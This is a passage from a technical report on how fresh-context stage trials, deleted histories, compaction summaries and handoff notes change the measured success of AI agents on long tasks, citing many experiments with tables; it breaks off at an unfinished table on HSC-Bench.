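The accumulated history helps when it contains useful information that the agent can't easily get from its files and instructions. A fresh-context stage trial leaves out that information, so it can make an agent look less capable than it would be in a full run.

### Progress in the environment and progress in the context

When an agent cleans the air-pollution data, it produces a table in a folder. This progress is in the environment, so an agent with a fresh context can open the table and continue. Other progress exists only in the context, because the agent didn't write it down. The agent may have found a fact, ruled out an option, made a plan or worked out how a tool behaves.

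| Stage | Progress in the environment | Progress that may exist only in the context |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find a dataset | The raw file | The publisher's warning that a sensor changed in June |
| 2. Clean it | The cleaned table | The reason for leaving out two weeks of readings |
| 3. Fit a model | The saved model | Five kinds of model that did worse, and a plan to discuss them in the report |
| 4. Write a report | The finished document | The result of a test upload, which showed that the website rejects large images |

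In a trial of stage 4, the agent would lack everything in the right-hand column for stages 1 to 3 that the evaluator left out of the short description. An evaluator who cleaned the data by hand might not know that any of this information existed. The agent would then have to write the report without knowing why two weeks of readings were missing.

*Pack Light, CarryOn* (Lu, McAuley and Zhang, 2026) describes a case between the two, in which progress exists only inside a particular application or session, as with a half-completed form in an open browser window. The form is part of the environment, but it helps only if the agent knows to go back to it.

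An agent can sometimes recover what it has lost, but this takes time. Suppose ten settings for the model look equally plausible, only one works, and the agent has time to test five. An agent that ruled out five of them earlier is certain to find the right one. An agent with a fresh context has a 50% chance, so the context effect is 2. If each agent had time to test all ten, both would succeed and the context effect would be 1.

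Agents that keep good notes lose less when their context is cleared, because the notes are part of the environment. But a prepared state usually doesn't include such notes, so a stage trial would still underestimate the agent, because of the start-state effect rather than the context effect.

Results from different kinds of task roughly fit this distinction. *When the harness decides success* (2026) cites an experiment by Mehta and Datta on the household tasks in ALFWorld, where an agent has to remember what it has seen in each place. Deleting old turns cut success from 56.7% to 22.0%, and preserving the agent's plan didn't make up the difference. Most of a coding agent's progress is already in the code, and Fan and colleagues found that letting a coding agent recover removed text didn't improve its accuracy.

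MiniMax (2025), a language model developer, tested a model with and without its reasoning from earlier turns. Keeping the reasoning raised the score from 31.4 to 44.0 on BrowseComp, a test of web search, but only from 67.2 to 69.4 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software. These are the developer's own figures, and a model trained with its earlier reasoning in context might also do worse without it simply because the shorter history is unfamiliar.

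### Keeping or deleting a record of failures

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *When to Forget*, made one of the closest comparisons by changing the history while leaving the environment the same. Their agents filled the slots of a plan, such as a course schedule or the parts list for a computer, with items that met a set of constraints. The researchers took runs in which the agent had made at least two failed attempts and chose checkpoints after those failures. They restored each checkpoint by replaying the recorded tool calls, then continued in three ways:

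- They kept the full record of the latest two or three failures.
- They compressed it to a short list of the items that had failed.
- They deleted it, along with other mentions of the same failures in the agent's own messages.

The rest of the history stayed in the context. They ran each version three times from every checkpoint, with the following success rates.

| Model | Record kept | Record compressed | Record deleted |
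|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 96.3% | 81.5% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.5% | 80.8% | 90.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.5% | 89.1% | 91.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 73.9% | 67.7% | 72.6% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 91.9% | 88.3% | 90.1% |

All five models did best with the full record. Qwen3-4B's success rate with the full record was 1.32 times its rate with no record, and this ratio is the context effect of that one block of text. For GPT-OSS-20B and Hunyuan-A13B, the ratio was only 1.02. Four of the models did worse with the compressed record than with none, so giving an agent part of the missing information doesn't always bring its success rate closer to that of the full run.

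Chen and colleagues used only checkpoints from runs that later succeeded with the record in context, which biased the comparison toward keeping the record. For example, suppose that at half of all checkpoints an agent succeeds 100% of the time with the record and 60% without it, and at the other half these rates are reversed. On average, the record makes no difference. But if we select only checkpoints where one run with the record succeeded, more of them will be checkpoints where the record helps. The average success rate at the selected checkpoints would be 85% with the record and 75% without it.

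This kind of selection could therefore explain the differences of one to six points between keeping and deleting the record for four of the models. It is less likely to explain all of Qwen3-4B's 23-point difference. The full-run rate qᵢ also excludes some runs, but only those that failed before the stage began.

The effect also varied by type of plan. With the record deleted, GPT-OSS-20B's success rate rose from 72.2% to 79.6% on computer parts but fell from 59.3% to 42.6% on meals.

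### The same record at different steps

Chen and colleagues also followed one block of text through a single course-selection run by Qwen3-8B. By step 15, the agent had tried six courses in the same slot, and all six had failed. The researchers restored the run at seven points between steps 15 and 27 and tested each version of the record five times.

| | Record kept | Record compressed | Record deleted |
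|---|---|---|---|
| Successes from step 15 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Successes from step 27 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Steps to fill the slot from step 27 | 2 | 2 | 12 |

At step 15, the agent needed the full record. Without it, the agent used up its 35 remaining steps without filling the slot. A compressed version that listed all six failed courses didn't help, so the agent must have depended on something else in the full record.

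By step 27, with a compressed record, the agent worked just as quickly as with the full one and used 8% fewer tokens. Deleting the record made the agent take ten more steps. It had enough steps left to succeed, but an agent with a lower step limit could have failed.

This is one run of one task, and the five repetitions add little because the model's settings left almost no randomness. It still shows why the context effect can change between stages even when the text stays the same.

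In a broader test with 286 checkpoints from 39 tasks, the three versions had equal success at 196 checkpoints. Chen and colleagues ranked the versions by success first, then by measures such as how quickly the agent recovered and how often it repeated failures. Deletion ranked first at 144 checkpoints, keeping at 94 and compression at 48. Old failures were often unnecessary, but the agent needed them at some points, and the best version changed between checkpoints in 38 of the 39 tasks.

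### Deleting an agent's reasoning

In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of removing an agent's reasoning while keeping its tool results. They restored a DeepSeek-V4-Flash agent to a fixed point in an office task, deleted different parts of its reasoning and let it continue. They then used a set of rules to score the result from 0 to 1.

| Earlier reasoning in context | Score |
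|---|---|
| All | 0.872 |
| Latest only | 0.872 |
| All except the latest | 0.760 |
| None | 0.675 |

Only the latest reasoning seemed to matter, probably because it contained conclusions that the agent had not yet acted on. In another test, where the agent had already written the relevant code to a file, deleting its reasoning left the score unchanged at 0.759, but the agent wrote 2.5 times as much new reasoning.

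The size of the loss is uncertain. A second test from a fixed point in an office task again gave a score of 0.872 with all the reasoning, but the score with none was 0.815. The loss was therefore 0.057, compared with 0.197 in the first test. The tests also covered very few situations.

Information in tool results can be easier to recover. When Wang and colleagues hid an error message that the agent had already seen, the agent reran the command and got the same error in all nine trials. When the message was visible, the agent went straight to editing the code in all nine. Hiding the message added a turn, but the agent recovered the information.

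Over whole runs, however, deleting all of the agent's earlier reasoning while keeping its actions and the tool results raised its average score on 80 tasks from 62.7 to 71.8 out of 100. Scores on security tasks rose by 23 points, while those on coding tasks hardly changed. Deleting only a random 5% of the reasoning raised the security score by 20 points, which is hard to explain as a benefit of forgetting. The unmodified agent may have had an unusually bad set of runs, or almost any change to the history may have disrupted a habit that lowered its scores on these tasks.

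The whole-run result is consistent with the loss in the office task. An agent that loses its reasoning after every turn may learn more from its tool results or act on its conclusions sooner. In the office test, and at the start of a later stage trial, the agent loses all its accumulated reasoning at once.

### Finished work and unfinished business

Even when its work is saved in files, an agent may need to know what remains to be done. Lu and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7 on 40 long computer tasks from the OSWorld 2.0 benchmark, such as editing a slide presentation. Their harness, CarryOn, regularly replaces older history with a record of completed work and findings, including their locations and any conditions for using them, and a record of current goals, constraints and unresolved problems. It leaves the most recent interactions in the context unchanged.

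The researchers hid one kind of record at a time.

| What the agent received | Average score, with partial credit | Tasks fully completed | Calls to the model per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both records | 55.9% | 9 of 40 | 282 |
| No record of goals and problems | 44.0% | 7 of 40 | 274 |
| No record of completed work | 44.6% | 10 of 40 | 349 |

The agent needed 24% more calls without the record of completed work, because it had to find or redo earlier results. Removing the record of goals and problems left the number of calls about the same, but the agent missed more of what the tasks required. A stage trial's instructions would restore the main goal but might omit a constraint that the agent discovered during the run.

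These losses are large when tasks are scored with partial credit, but a chained estimate counts only complete success. By that measure, the agent did slightly better without the record of completed work, though the differences of one or two tasks could easily be chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the missing information affects how the agent works, but weak evidence of how large the context effect is.

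### When starting again works better

On some search tasks, agents do better when the harness deletes nearly all of their history. In *When History Is Multimodal*, Su, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3.5 Flash on 700 questions from four tests of web search. They compared keeping the agent's full history with deleting all but the most recent part whenever the context reached 64,000 tokens. Deleting the history raised average accuracy from 69.0% to 73.7%. Most of the gain came from the English BrowseComp questions, where accuracy rose from 59.8% to 71.3%, while two of the tests showed almost no difference.

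Su and colleagues suggest that each deletion gives the agent another attempt at the question. If q₁ is the chance that the first attempt fails, q₂ the chance that the second fails after the first has failed, and so on, then

P(success within K attempts) = 1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × q_K

If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, at least one of three independent attempts would succeed 66% of the time. A single long search would have to do better than that to justify keeping the history. Extra attempts help less if they tend to fail on the same questions. If the agent has a 60% chance per attempt on half of the questions and no chance on the rest, the first attempt still succeeds 30% of the time, but at least one of three succeeds only 47% of the time. Su and colleagues call this explanation plausible but didn't test whether it causes the gain.

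*AgentSwing* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2026) divides success into the chance that the agent answers at all and the chance that its answer is correct. With the full history, agents answered more questions, but their answers were less reliable. The researchers also varied how long the context could grow before each reset. On questions that the agents answered at every limit, accuracy fell as the limit rose.

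Resetting the context raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score on BrowseComp from 43.5% to 58.0% and raised two other models' scores by 10 and 11 points. But a run with the full history failed when it filled the context window, while a run with resets could continue for up to 400 turns. *REDSearcher* (2026) describes the same method as exchanging memory for room to keep searching. Part of the gain probably came from this extra room, so it doesn't measure the harm from old text.

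Starting again worked less well when the agent had to combine evidence from several places. Su and colleagues found that deletion lowered accuracy on two tests that involved searching for and inspecting images, from 27.3% to 24.7% on one and from 23.3% to 21.8% on the other. On a set of data-analysis tasks, it raised the average score slightly, from 0.38 to 0.40.

Deleting everything helped on BrowseComp, while MiniMax found that discarding only the reasoning hurt, but the timing was different. MiniMax's comparison discarded the reasoning from all earlier turns, so the agent could never build on it. An agent that is reset when its context reaches the limit can connect its findings until then, and it loses them only after a long search has failed to produce an answer.

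The benefit of resets may not carry over to stage trials. A reset interrupts an agent that hasn't found an answer, while a later stage begins just after the agent has succeeded at something, so the agent's recent approach is more likely to be worth keeping.

Some search agents combine the benefits of a fresh context and accumulated history. *Traverse* (2026) describes an agent that starts a new context when its search stalls but keeps its evidence and failed hypotheses. *GLM-5* (2026) also reports that keeping the latest turns between resets worked better than resets alone.

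### Predicting the direction of the context effect

The context effect is probably above 1 when the next stage depends on information that exists only in the context, the short description omits it, and the agent has too little time to find it again. If the information is already in the files, or the agent can recover it in a few spare turns, the effect should be close to or below 1, because the old text adds length and distraction with little benefit.

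Whether the history helps also depends on the agent's situation. *REM* (2026) argues that a coding agent that has already located a bug gains little from records of past attempts and may be misled by them, while one that has run out of ideas can benefit. The history is also more likely to hurt if it commits the agent to a wrong approach, as with contextual drag.

In the air-pollution task, stage 2 should have a context effect near 1, since the agent can clean the raw file without knowing how it found it. At stage 3, the history could help or hurt, because it may contain both a useful list of failed models and the mistaken reasons for replacing missing readings with zeros. At stage 4, the history should help if the report has to explain the earlier choices, but much less if the check only compares the report's numbers with the model's output, because the agent can get those from the files.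 At stage 5, the finished report contains nearly everything the agent needs, so the history adds little unless it includes something the agent learned about the website.

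## What does compaction do to the rest of a run?

By the later stages of a long run, the harness has often replaced the older part of the history with a summary. Developers call this compaction. A fresh-context stage trial may then leave out a summary of a few thousand tokens, usually written by the model itself, instead of 150,000 tokens of old text. Some experiments find that agents do worse with such a summary than with the full history, and others find that they do better.

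### How compaction works

Anthropic's *Compaction* describes the procedure for Claude models:

1. Anthropic's servers check whether the context has passed a trigger, which is 150,000 tokens by default.
2. If it has, Claude writes a summary. The default instructions ask for anything that would help it continue, such as the current state, the next steps and what it has learned.
3. The servers drop everything before the summary, and Claude continues from there.

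A newer version lets developers choose when to compact. It also lets them keep the latest turns word for word and summarize only the older ones. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* recommends this version wherever it is available.

Harnesses can also shorten the context without summarizing it. Truncation deletes the oldest turns. A milder method removes old tool results but leaves the rest of the conversation. Anthropic's *Context editing* recommends this method for agents that use many tools. Anthropic's version clears the oldest results first and replaces them with placeholder text.

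| Method | What happens to the old text | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | The harness deletes the oldest turns | The agent loses everything in them |
| Clearing tool results | The harness replaces old results with a placeholder | The agent has to fetch a result again |
| Summary | A model rewrites the history as a shorter text | The model omits something or gets it wrong |

Only summarization can add a false statement to the context. In the air-pollution task, truncation might remove the publisher's warning that a sensor changed in June, while a summary might keep the warning but give the wrong month.

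On long tasks, compaction happens repeatedly. Suppose the agent produces 600,000 tokens and each summary takes 10,000. With a trigger of 150,000 tokens, the harness compacts the context four times. The model writes the second summary from the first summary and the newer turns, so it can't restore a fact the first one omitted unless the agent has come across it again. If each compaction preserved a particular fact 90% of the time, the fact would survive all four only 66% of the time.

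The harness determines how often compaction happens. In Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, compaction starts by default at 90% of the context window, according to UK AISI's *Compaction*. With a one-million-token window, that is 900,000 tokens, so the same 600,000-token run would finish without compaction. An evaluator may also be unable to check what the agent still knows after compaction, since OpenAI returns the compacted context in encrypted form.

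### Continuing 200 tasks from a summary

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often an agent could finish a task after a summary replaced its history. They used 79 BrowseComp search questions, 96 SWE-bench coding tasks and 25 office tasks, and kept only tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the search and coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 Codex on the office tasks.

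For each task, the researchers took one successful run and cut it 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through. Another model then summarized the history up to that point in about 10% of its original length. The agent received the original instructions and the summary, and continued from the environment's state at the cut. It could take no more actions than the original run had needed after that point. The researchers tested twelve summarizing models and ran three continuations from each summary.

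On average, the agent completed 56.7% of the tasks. It did best with summaries by Claude Opus 5, at 68.5%, and worst with those by Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro, at 46.0%. The averages were 74% for coding tasks, 43% for search and 32% for office work.

Chen and colleagues also ran the search and coding tasks with no history or summary, so that the agent received only the original instructions.

| Task and starting point | Cut at 25% | Cut at 50% | Cut at 75% |
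|---|---|---|---|
| Search, with a summary | 52.9% | 42.6% | 34.6% |
| Search, instructions only | 26.9% | 15.4% | 7.4% |
| Coding, with a summary and the agent's code | 64.0% | 72.7% | 86.1% |
| Coding, instructions only, with the agent's code | 66.7% | 58.1% | 71.9% |
| Coding, instructions only, with the original code | 48.5% | 35.5% | 15.6% |

Search tasks were harder to continue after later cuts because nearly all of the agent's progress was in the context, while coding tasks were easier because more of the progress was in the files. Given a summary, the agent completed 86.9% of coding tasks when it had edited at least one file before the cut and 53.0% when it had not.

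The runs given only the instructions and the agent's code are fresh-context trials from reached states. Comparing them with the runs that had a summary gives a context effect for full runs that use compaction. For coding, the ratios are 0.96, 1.25 and 1.20 at the three cuts. For search, they are 2.0, 2.8 and 4.7, so a chained estimate from fresh-context trials would be far too low.

Ordinary stage trials should show a smaller effect because they come with a short description and their own budget. In this test, the search agent had to start the question again without being told about the earlier work. After a cut at 75%, it had only a quarter of the original run's actions left.

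### How much of the loss comes from the test

Chen and colleagues had no control in which the agent continued from the same point with its full history and the same limit on actions, so the average of 56.7% doesn't show how many of the other 43% of attempts failed because of compaction. They relied instead on the three earlier successes to show that the agent could reliably finish.

Three successes can exaggerate an agent's reliability on a task. Suppose the agent solves half of the candidate tasks every time and the other half 70% of the time. All of the first half and 34% of the second would pass the screening. The agent's average success rate on the selected tasks would then be 92%, so repeating them under identical conditions would show an eight-point drop from the 100% seen in screening.

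The limit on actions could create a much larger loss. Suppose the agent continued with its full history and was as capable as in the original run, but the number of actions it needed varied by chance. Ignoring ties, it would need more actions than the original run about half the time, and the test would count those attempts as failures.

The last row of the table shows how much a tight limit on actions can matter. For the cut at 25%, the agent started the task from the beginning with the original code, but was allowed only about three-quarters as many actions as the original run. Even without any harm from a summary, it solved only 48.5% of the tasks it had previously solved in all three attempts.

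More than 90% of the failed continuations in each type of task ran out of actions. Chen and colleagues argue that the action limit can't fully explain these failures, because among search tasks cut at the same point, those with larger allowances didn't succeed significantly more often. But tasks with larger allowances are also longer and perhaps harder, so this comparison doesn't show whether more actions would have helped on the same task.

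The summaries caused some of the failures. The agent, the tasks and the action limits were the same for all twelve summarizing models, and the difference of 22.5 points between the best and the worst is too large to be due to chance, so it must come mainly from the summaries.

The histories were also much shorter than those that trigger compaction in practice. In the coding tasks, they averaged between 2,300 and 5,500 tokens, so the summaries were limited to about 230 to 550 tokens. At Anthropic's default trigger, a summary of the same proportion could use 15,000 tokens. Short histories also contain less outdated text for a summary to remove, so the test probably misses much of compaction's potential benefit.

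### What goes wrong in a summary

Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol list the information that the agent would need at each cut and check the summaries against it. The summaries preserved 69% of the items, omitted 25% and distorted nearly 6%.

In one coding task, the agent had found an existing function it needed for a bug fix but hadn't used it yet. Four of the twelve summaries left the function out, and the agent failed with all four. Finding the function again could take half of its eight remaining actions. The agent fixed the bug with four of the eight summaries that mentioned the function.

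A summary can also contain the right fact but misrepresent what the agent had concluded from it. One search task asked about an article with seven authors, and the agent had found a promising article but moved on because it had eight. All twelve summaries mentioned the eight authors. Three clearly ruled the article out, and a fourth noted the mismatch without suggesting another check. The agent found the right answer with all four. The other eight summaries left open whether the article could be the answer, and with five of them the agent used up all 39 remaining actions.

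*CompactionRL* (2026) identifies similar faults in summaries of coding work: wrong explanations of why a test failed, outdated descriptions of the code, and false claims that the task was finished. In one case, a model presented an old database failure as the current test result, although a later test had passed. The agent kept trying to fix a problem that no longer existed and eventually failed.

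*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traces failed runs back to individual statements in summaries. In one run, the model's summary gave a total of $531.00 for one person, which didn't match the transactions it had seen, and the agent used that figure in its final answer. In another, the model added a reminder to the summary to report the result, although the task didn't ask for an answer.

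When an evaluator writes an accurate description for a stage trial, the agent avoids these errors, which biases the chained estimate upwards. The description may also leave out useful information that the summary contains, which biases the estimate downwards.

### Repeated compaction makes success less consistent

*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied repeated compaction on 147 tasks from AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. An agent in AppWorld can usually look up old information again, so a summary is less essential than in a web search. MiniMax-M3 did the tasks and wrote the summaries, with its context limited to 16,000 tokens or fewer.

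The agent did best with its full history. When its context was limited to 16,000, 8,000 or 4,000 tokens, deleting the oldest turns worked as well as summarizing them or slightly better. Summaries had a clear advantage only at the smallest limit, below 4,000 tokens, where the agent succeeded 72.8% of the time with summaries and 42.2% with deletion. Success also fell more sharply on longer tasks.

As the limit shrank, the number of tasks the agent solved in only one of two runs rose. If an agent succeeds 95% of the time on a task, it has a 90% chance of succeeding twice in a row and a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once in two tries. At a success rate of 70%, these chances are 49% and 91%. A moderate drop in the success rate therefore makes the agent much less consistent, but it can still solve most tasks at least once in two tries.

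Success was lower partly because the agent had trouble recognizing when it had finished. Min and colleagues went back to the last decision in runs that had used compaction and sampled the model's next action with different versions of the history. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, the model ended the task in 44.6% of samples with a summary, 77.2% with only the most recent turns, and 66.6% with the full history.

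They also restored the environment at 590 points where compaction had occurred, then let the agent continue with and without the new summary. With the summary, the agent's first action failed or was blocked about 11 percentage points more often. From the second action on, it also repeated earlier calls more often.

These limits are far below the defaults in current harnesses, so the effects may not be the same size at those defaults. But the effects suggest that the timing of compaction within a stage matters. If compaction happens just after the agent has published the air-pollution report, the agent might treat the work as unfinished and publish the report again.

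### Testing one compaction at a time

*Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes the kind of control that *CompAct-Bench* lacks. The researchers first ran 90 AppWorld tasks three times each with GPT-5.6 Luna and MiniMax-M3. As the context limit shrank, the share of tasks solved in all three runs fell much faster than the share solved at least once.

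They examined 197 compactions from 82 runs to find out which were responsible. For each one, they restored the environment and ran nine continuations with the context as it stood just before compaction and nine with the summary. They turned off further compaction so it couldn't affect the comparison.

Most compactions did little damage. Only 11 of the 197, or about 6%, lowered the success rate by more than 50 percentage points. In the 15 runs that had originally failed, 43 of 67 compactions left the success rate unchanged, 20 lowered it and four raised it. Compaction made the remaining work longer in 151 cases, but by more than five steps in only 12.

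With nine continuations of each kind, many of the smaller differences could be due to chance. Even if the agent's true success rate were 90% both with and without the summary, the nine attempts with the summary would have fewer successes than the nine without it about a third of the time. Failed runs are also more likely to contain a bad summary, so their results overstate the harm from a typical compaction.

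Min and colleagues prove that the effects of single compactions add up to the effect on the whole run:

success without compaction − success with compaction = average total of H₁ + H₂ + …

H₁ is the loss from the first compaction in a run, H₂ the loss from the second, and so on. Each H is the success rate when the run continues from the context just before that compaction, minus the rate when it continues from the summary, with no later compaction in either case. The equation holds because we can turn a run without compaction into one with compaction by adding one compaction at a time. If every run has five compactions, and each lowers the success rate by two percentage points on average, the total loss is ten points.

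The loss also depends on the instructions for writing the summaries. Min and colleagues used the most harmful cases to improve those instructions, which brought success close to the level without compaction and occasionally above it.

### When the model fails to write a summary

An evaluator may assume compaction is working when it isn't. A request for a summary can fail, and Anthropic gives developers separate instructions for when no summary comes back.

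If this happened in an evaluation and the harness continued with too little of the history, the success rate would fall in full runs but not in stage trials too short to trigger compaction. The chained estimate would then be too high because of a broken harness, and a developer could make the agent more capable by repairing the harness, without changing the model. Evaluators can check for this by reading the context the model received after each compaction.

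### When compaction raises success

In *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that search agents did better with compaction than without it. They tested three open models on 150 questions from each of three search tests. In most versions, the harness shortened the context whenever it reached 30% of the model's maximum.

| What the harness did | GLM-4.7-Flash | MiniMax-M2.5 | MiMo-V2-Flash |
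|---|---|---|---|
| Kept everything | 36.6% | 54.6% | 48.9% |
| Deleted everything at 30% | 38.2% | 57.5% | 52.1% |
| Kept the latest three turns at 30% | 41.2% | 59.6% | 55.4% |
| Summarized at 30% | 41.5% | 59.3% | 54.7% |
| Let the model decide when to summarize | 46.4% | 63.9% | 59.2% |

Part of the gain may come from extra room to keep searching, as with the resets described earlier.

In the last version, the harness regularly prompted the model to decide whether to summarize. The prompt included instructions to summarize after settling part of the question, but not in the middle of a line of reasoning or when stuck. Without these instructions, GLM-4.7-Flash scored only 41.0%, about the same as with summaries at a fixed length. The end of a stage may therefore be a good time for compaction, since the agent has just finished a piece of work.

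Timing also mattered in mathematics. Qwen3.5-9B solved 32.5% of competition problems without compaction, 40.1% with summaries at fixed intervals and 47.3% when it chose when to summarize. Comparing the results with and without compaction is unfair, because the model used about 16,000 tokens per problem without it and 90,000 with it. But the two summary methods used nearly the same number of tokens, so the difference between their results is better evidence that timing matters.

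Individual summaries could still do harm. Li and colleagues compared a smaller model's answers before and after summaries made at fixed intervals. The answer changed from wrong to right 1,486 times and from right to wrong 1,009 times.

A model writing a summary can also find something the agent overlooked. In the longest search run in *CompAct-Bench*, the agent had gone through 145 turns and about 700,000 characters without finding a good candidate, and it needed another 49 actions to reach the answer. With summaries from 11 of the 12 models, it usually succeeded, and successful continuations took a median of 14 actions. While summarizing, GPT-5.6-Sol found a relevant article in the old search results that the agent had never opened. With that summary, the agent confirmed the answer in three actions.

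Li and colleagues' results also allow a rough comparison between a summary and a fresh context, since deleting everything leaves the agent with little more than the question. Summaries raised success by only two to three points over deletion at the same trigger, or a factor of 1.03 to 1.09. In *CompAct-Bench*, the factor for search was 2.0 to 4.7.

Some of Li and colleagues' runs may have ended before the harness shortened anything, which would make the difference look smaller. The models also differed, but the number of remaining actions probably matters most. Agents that lost everything in Li and colleagues' study could often search again, while those in *CompAct-Bench* had only the actions left over from a successful run.

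## What is lost when a new session starts from a handoff note?

In a fresh-context stage trial, a new session receives files it didn't produce and a short text about them. The same thing happens in ordinary use when an agent ends a session by writing a handoff note and a new session continues from it. The note usually preserves the agent's conclusions but leaves out observations the agent didn't yet understand. A correct description written by an evaluator can instead give the new session conclusions the agent would never have reached.

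### Three texts for the same stage

Suppose the agent sees one station's readings drop in June while cleaning the air-pollution data. It has already read the publisher's warning about a new sensor but doesn't connect it to the drop. A new session that starts stage 3 from the cleaned table could receive one of three texts.

| Text | Author | What it contains about June |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The evaluator | The station's new sensor reads lower, so the model must correct for it |
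| Handoff note | The earlier agent | Nothing, because the drop didn't seem important |
| Transcript | Recorded by the harness | The publisher's warning and the drop, thousands of tokens apart |

When its model fits badly after June, the agent could still work out what happened from the transcript, but with only the handoff note it would have to rediscover the drop and the publisher's warning.

Suppose the agent passes stage 3 in 80% of attempts if it knows about the sensor and 30% if it doesn't. If the agent has learned about the sensor in 60% of the full runs that reach stage 3, the success rate of those runs at that stage is 60% (0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30%). An evaluator whose description explains the sensor will measure 80%, or 1.33 times the true rate. An evaluator who never noticed the warning will leave it out and measure 30%, half the true rate. The files are the same in every case, so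 the error comes entirely from the description.

### Taking over interrupted coding work

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted coding agents during 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They stopped each run at up to three points: after the first edit to the source code, after the first test result following an edit, and after the first edit following a failed test. This gave them 181 sets of partly finished files.

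A new session then continued from each set. It received the original task and one of four forms of information about the earlier work: the files alone, the full record of the earlier session, a prose summary, or a structured note with fixed fields for items such as changed files, test results and remaining doubts. The new session was always told that another agent had worked on the task and that its claims needed checking. In the following results, the open model Qwen3.6-27B worked both before and after the interruption.

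| What the new session received | Tasks solved | Median number of events |
|---|---|---|
| Files only | 46.4% | 99 |
| Files and full record | 52.5% | 41 |
| Files and summary | 51.4% | 53 |
| Files and structured note | 50.8% | 55 |

An event is one action by the agent or one result from a tool. The files and the model stayed the same, so the ratio of the second row to the first, 1.13, approximates the effect of context. It is only an approximation because the new session received the record as a document about a previous agent rather than as its own history.

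The notes provided most of the benefit of the full record, although their gains of four to five points could be due to chance. Some of the gain came from preserving finished work. At 61 of the 181 handoff points, the files already contained a correct solution, and the new session only had to avoid breaking it. At the 110 handoff points where the work was unfinished and nothing was broken, the new session solved 26 tasks with files only, 30 with the full record, 31 with the summary and 29 with the structured note.

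The records had a much clearer effect on the amount of work. Without any record, the agent inspected files and reran tests to find out what its predecessor had done. It had time to do this because sessions could run for up to 500 steps. If the limit had been 70 events and the agents had behaved the same way, more than half of the files-only sessions would have reached it before finishing, while more than half of the others would have finished. A stage trial with a tight limit could therefore show a much larger loss of success than this experiment did.

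The record seemed most useful after a failed test, as in the earlier experiments on records of failures. At the 31 points that followed a failed test, the success rate was 35.5% with files only and 48.4% with the full record. The code contains the agent's latest edit, but it doesn't show which test failed or why the agent made the edit.

No type of text was best on every task. Only the session with the full record succeeded on one task, while only the session with the structured note succeeded on another. That note recorded the bug, the relevant test and a doubt about the partial fix. KC and Budathoki also found notes that left out the exact test command, and sessions that relied on an earlier session's mistaken interpretation instead of checking the files.

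### A new model is not the same as a new context

A stage trial normally uses the same model as the full run, but many handoff experiments change the model and the context together. When a smaller model, Devstral Small 2, took over Qwen's work, the full record raised Devstral's success rate from 34.3% to 49.2%. This gain of about 15 points was more than twice Qwen's gain from its own record. The record came from a model that did better on these tasks, so the result doesn't show how much Devstral's own history would have helped it.

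*The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2026) switched models partway through tasks from SWE-bench Verified. It paired Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Claude Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, and tested switches in both directions. The second model always inherited the edited files, along with either the full history, a summary, or only a fixed message that a previous agent had worked on the task. The success rates below are averaged over seven switching points and cover only tasks that the first model had not yet finished.

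| Switch | Full history | Summary by the first model | No history | Second model working alone from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku to Opus | 69.2% | 71.8% | 72.4% | 79.2% |
| Luna to Sol | 67.5% | 68.8% | 79.7% | 83.7% |
| Opus to Haiku | 65.6% | 66.8% | 60.9% | 54.6% |
| Sol to Luna | 81.0% | 79.8% | 75.4% | 63.6% |

A stronger model's history helped the weaker models, but a weaker model's history hurt the stronger ones. In all four rows, the difference between full history and no history is too large to be due to chance. The weaker models' edits probably did some harm as well, since Opus and Sol still solved fewer tasks without the history than when they worked alone from the original code.

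A weaker model's history doesn't always harm the stronger model that inherits it. On web-search questions from BrowseComp, Sol recovered about 96% of its advantage over Luna despite inheriting Luna's full history.

Ganz and colleagues changed the model at every switch, so they didn't measure how an agent's own history affects it. Their results do suggest a danger in preparing stage trials with a stronger model. If Opus completes the first two stages and writes a note for Haiku, Haiku starts stage 3 with help it wouldn't have had in its own run.

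Opus succeeded 70.5% of the time when told that a different model had written the earlier part of the history, only slightly up from 69.3% without that message, so failing to recognize the change of author was probably not the main problem.

Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, had nine models each write the last reply in a conversation, and varied only whether the same model or one of the other eight had written the earlier replies. On a test of following instructions that accumulate over three turns, switching models changed the success rate by between −8 and +13 points. The change was statistically significant for 18 of the 72 pairs of models, while chance alone would produce about four. The score also depended on how well the first model had followed the earlier instructions, so not all of the change came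 from how the last model used the earlier replies. On a reading test that scored only the last answer, switching changed scores by at most about four or five points.

Which model produced the earlier work also matters when evaluators reuse saved runs. *Reach or Solve?* (2026) compares language models before and after reinforcement learning by having one version work up to a certain point and the other continue from the same history. It reports that the trained version had a larger advantage in finishing tasks when it continued from histories that a trained model had produced. An evaluator who tests a new model from an older model's saved runs might therefore underestimate the improvement.

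### When the evaluator supplies the answer

Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, compared several kinds of handoff text with a correct description. Their test, HSC-Bench, includes 739 artificial tasks that GPT-5 begins and another model continues. In one task, the first agent has already changed the delivery address on an order, and the second has to report the state of the order without changing the address again. Each task has 8 to 17 criteria, and the second agent must meet all of them to pass.

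| What GPT-5.4 received | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| The latest part of the transcript | 44.7% |
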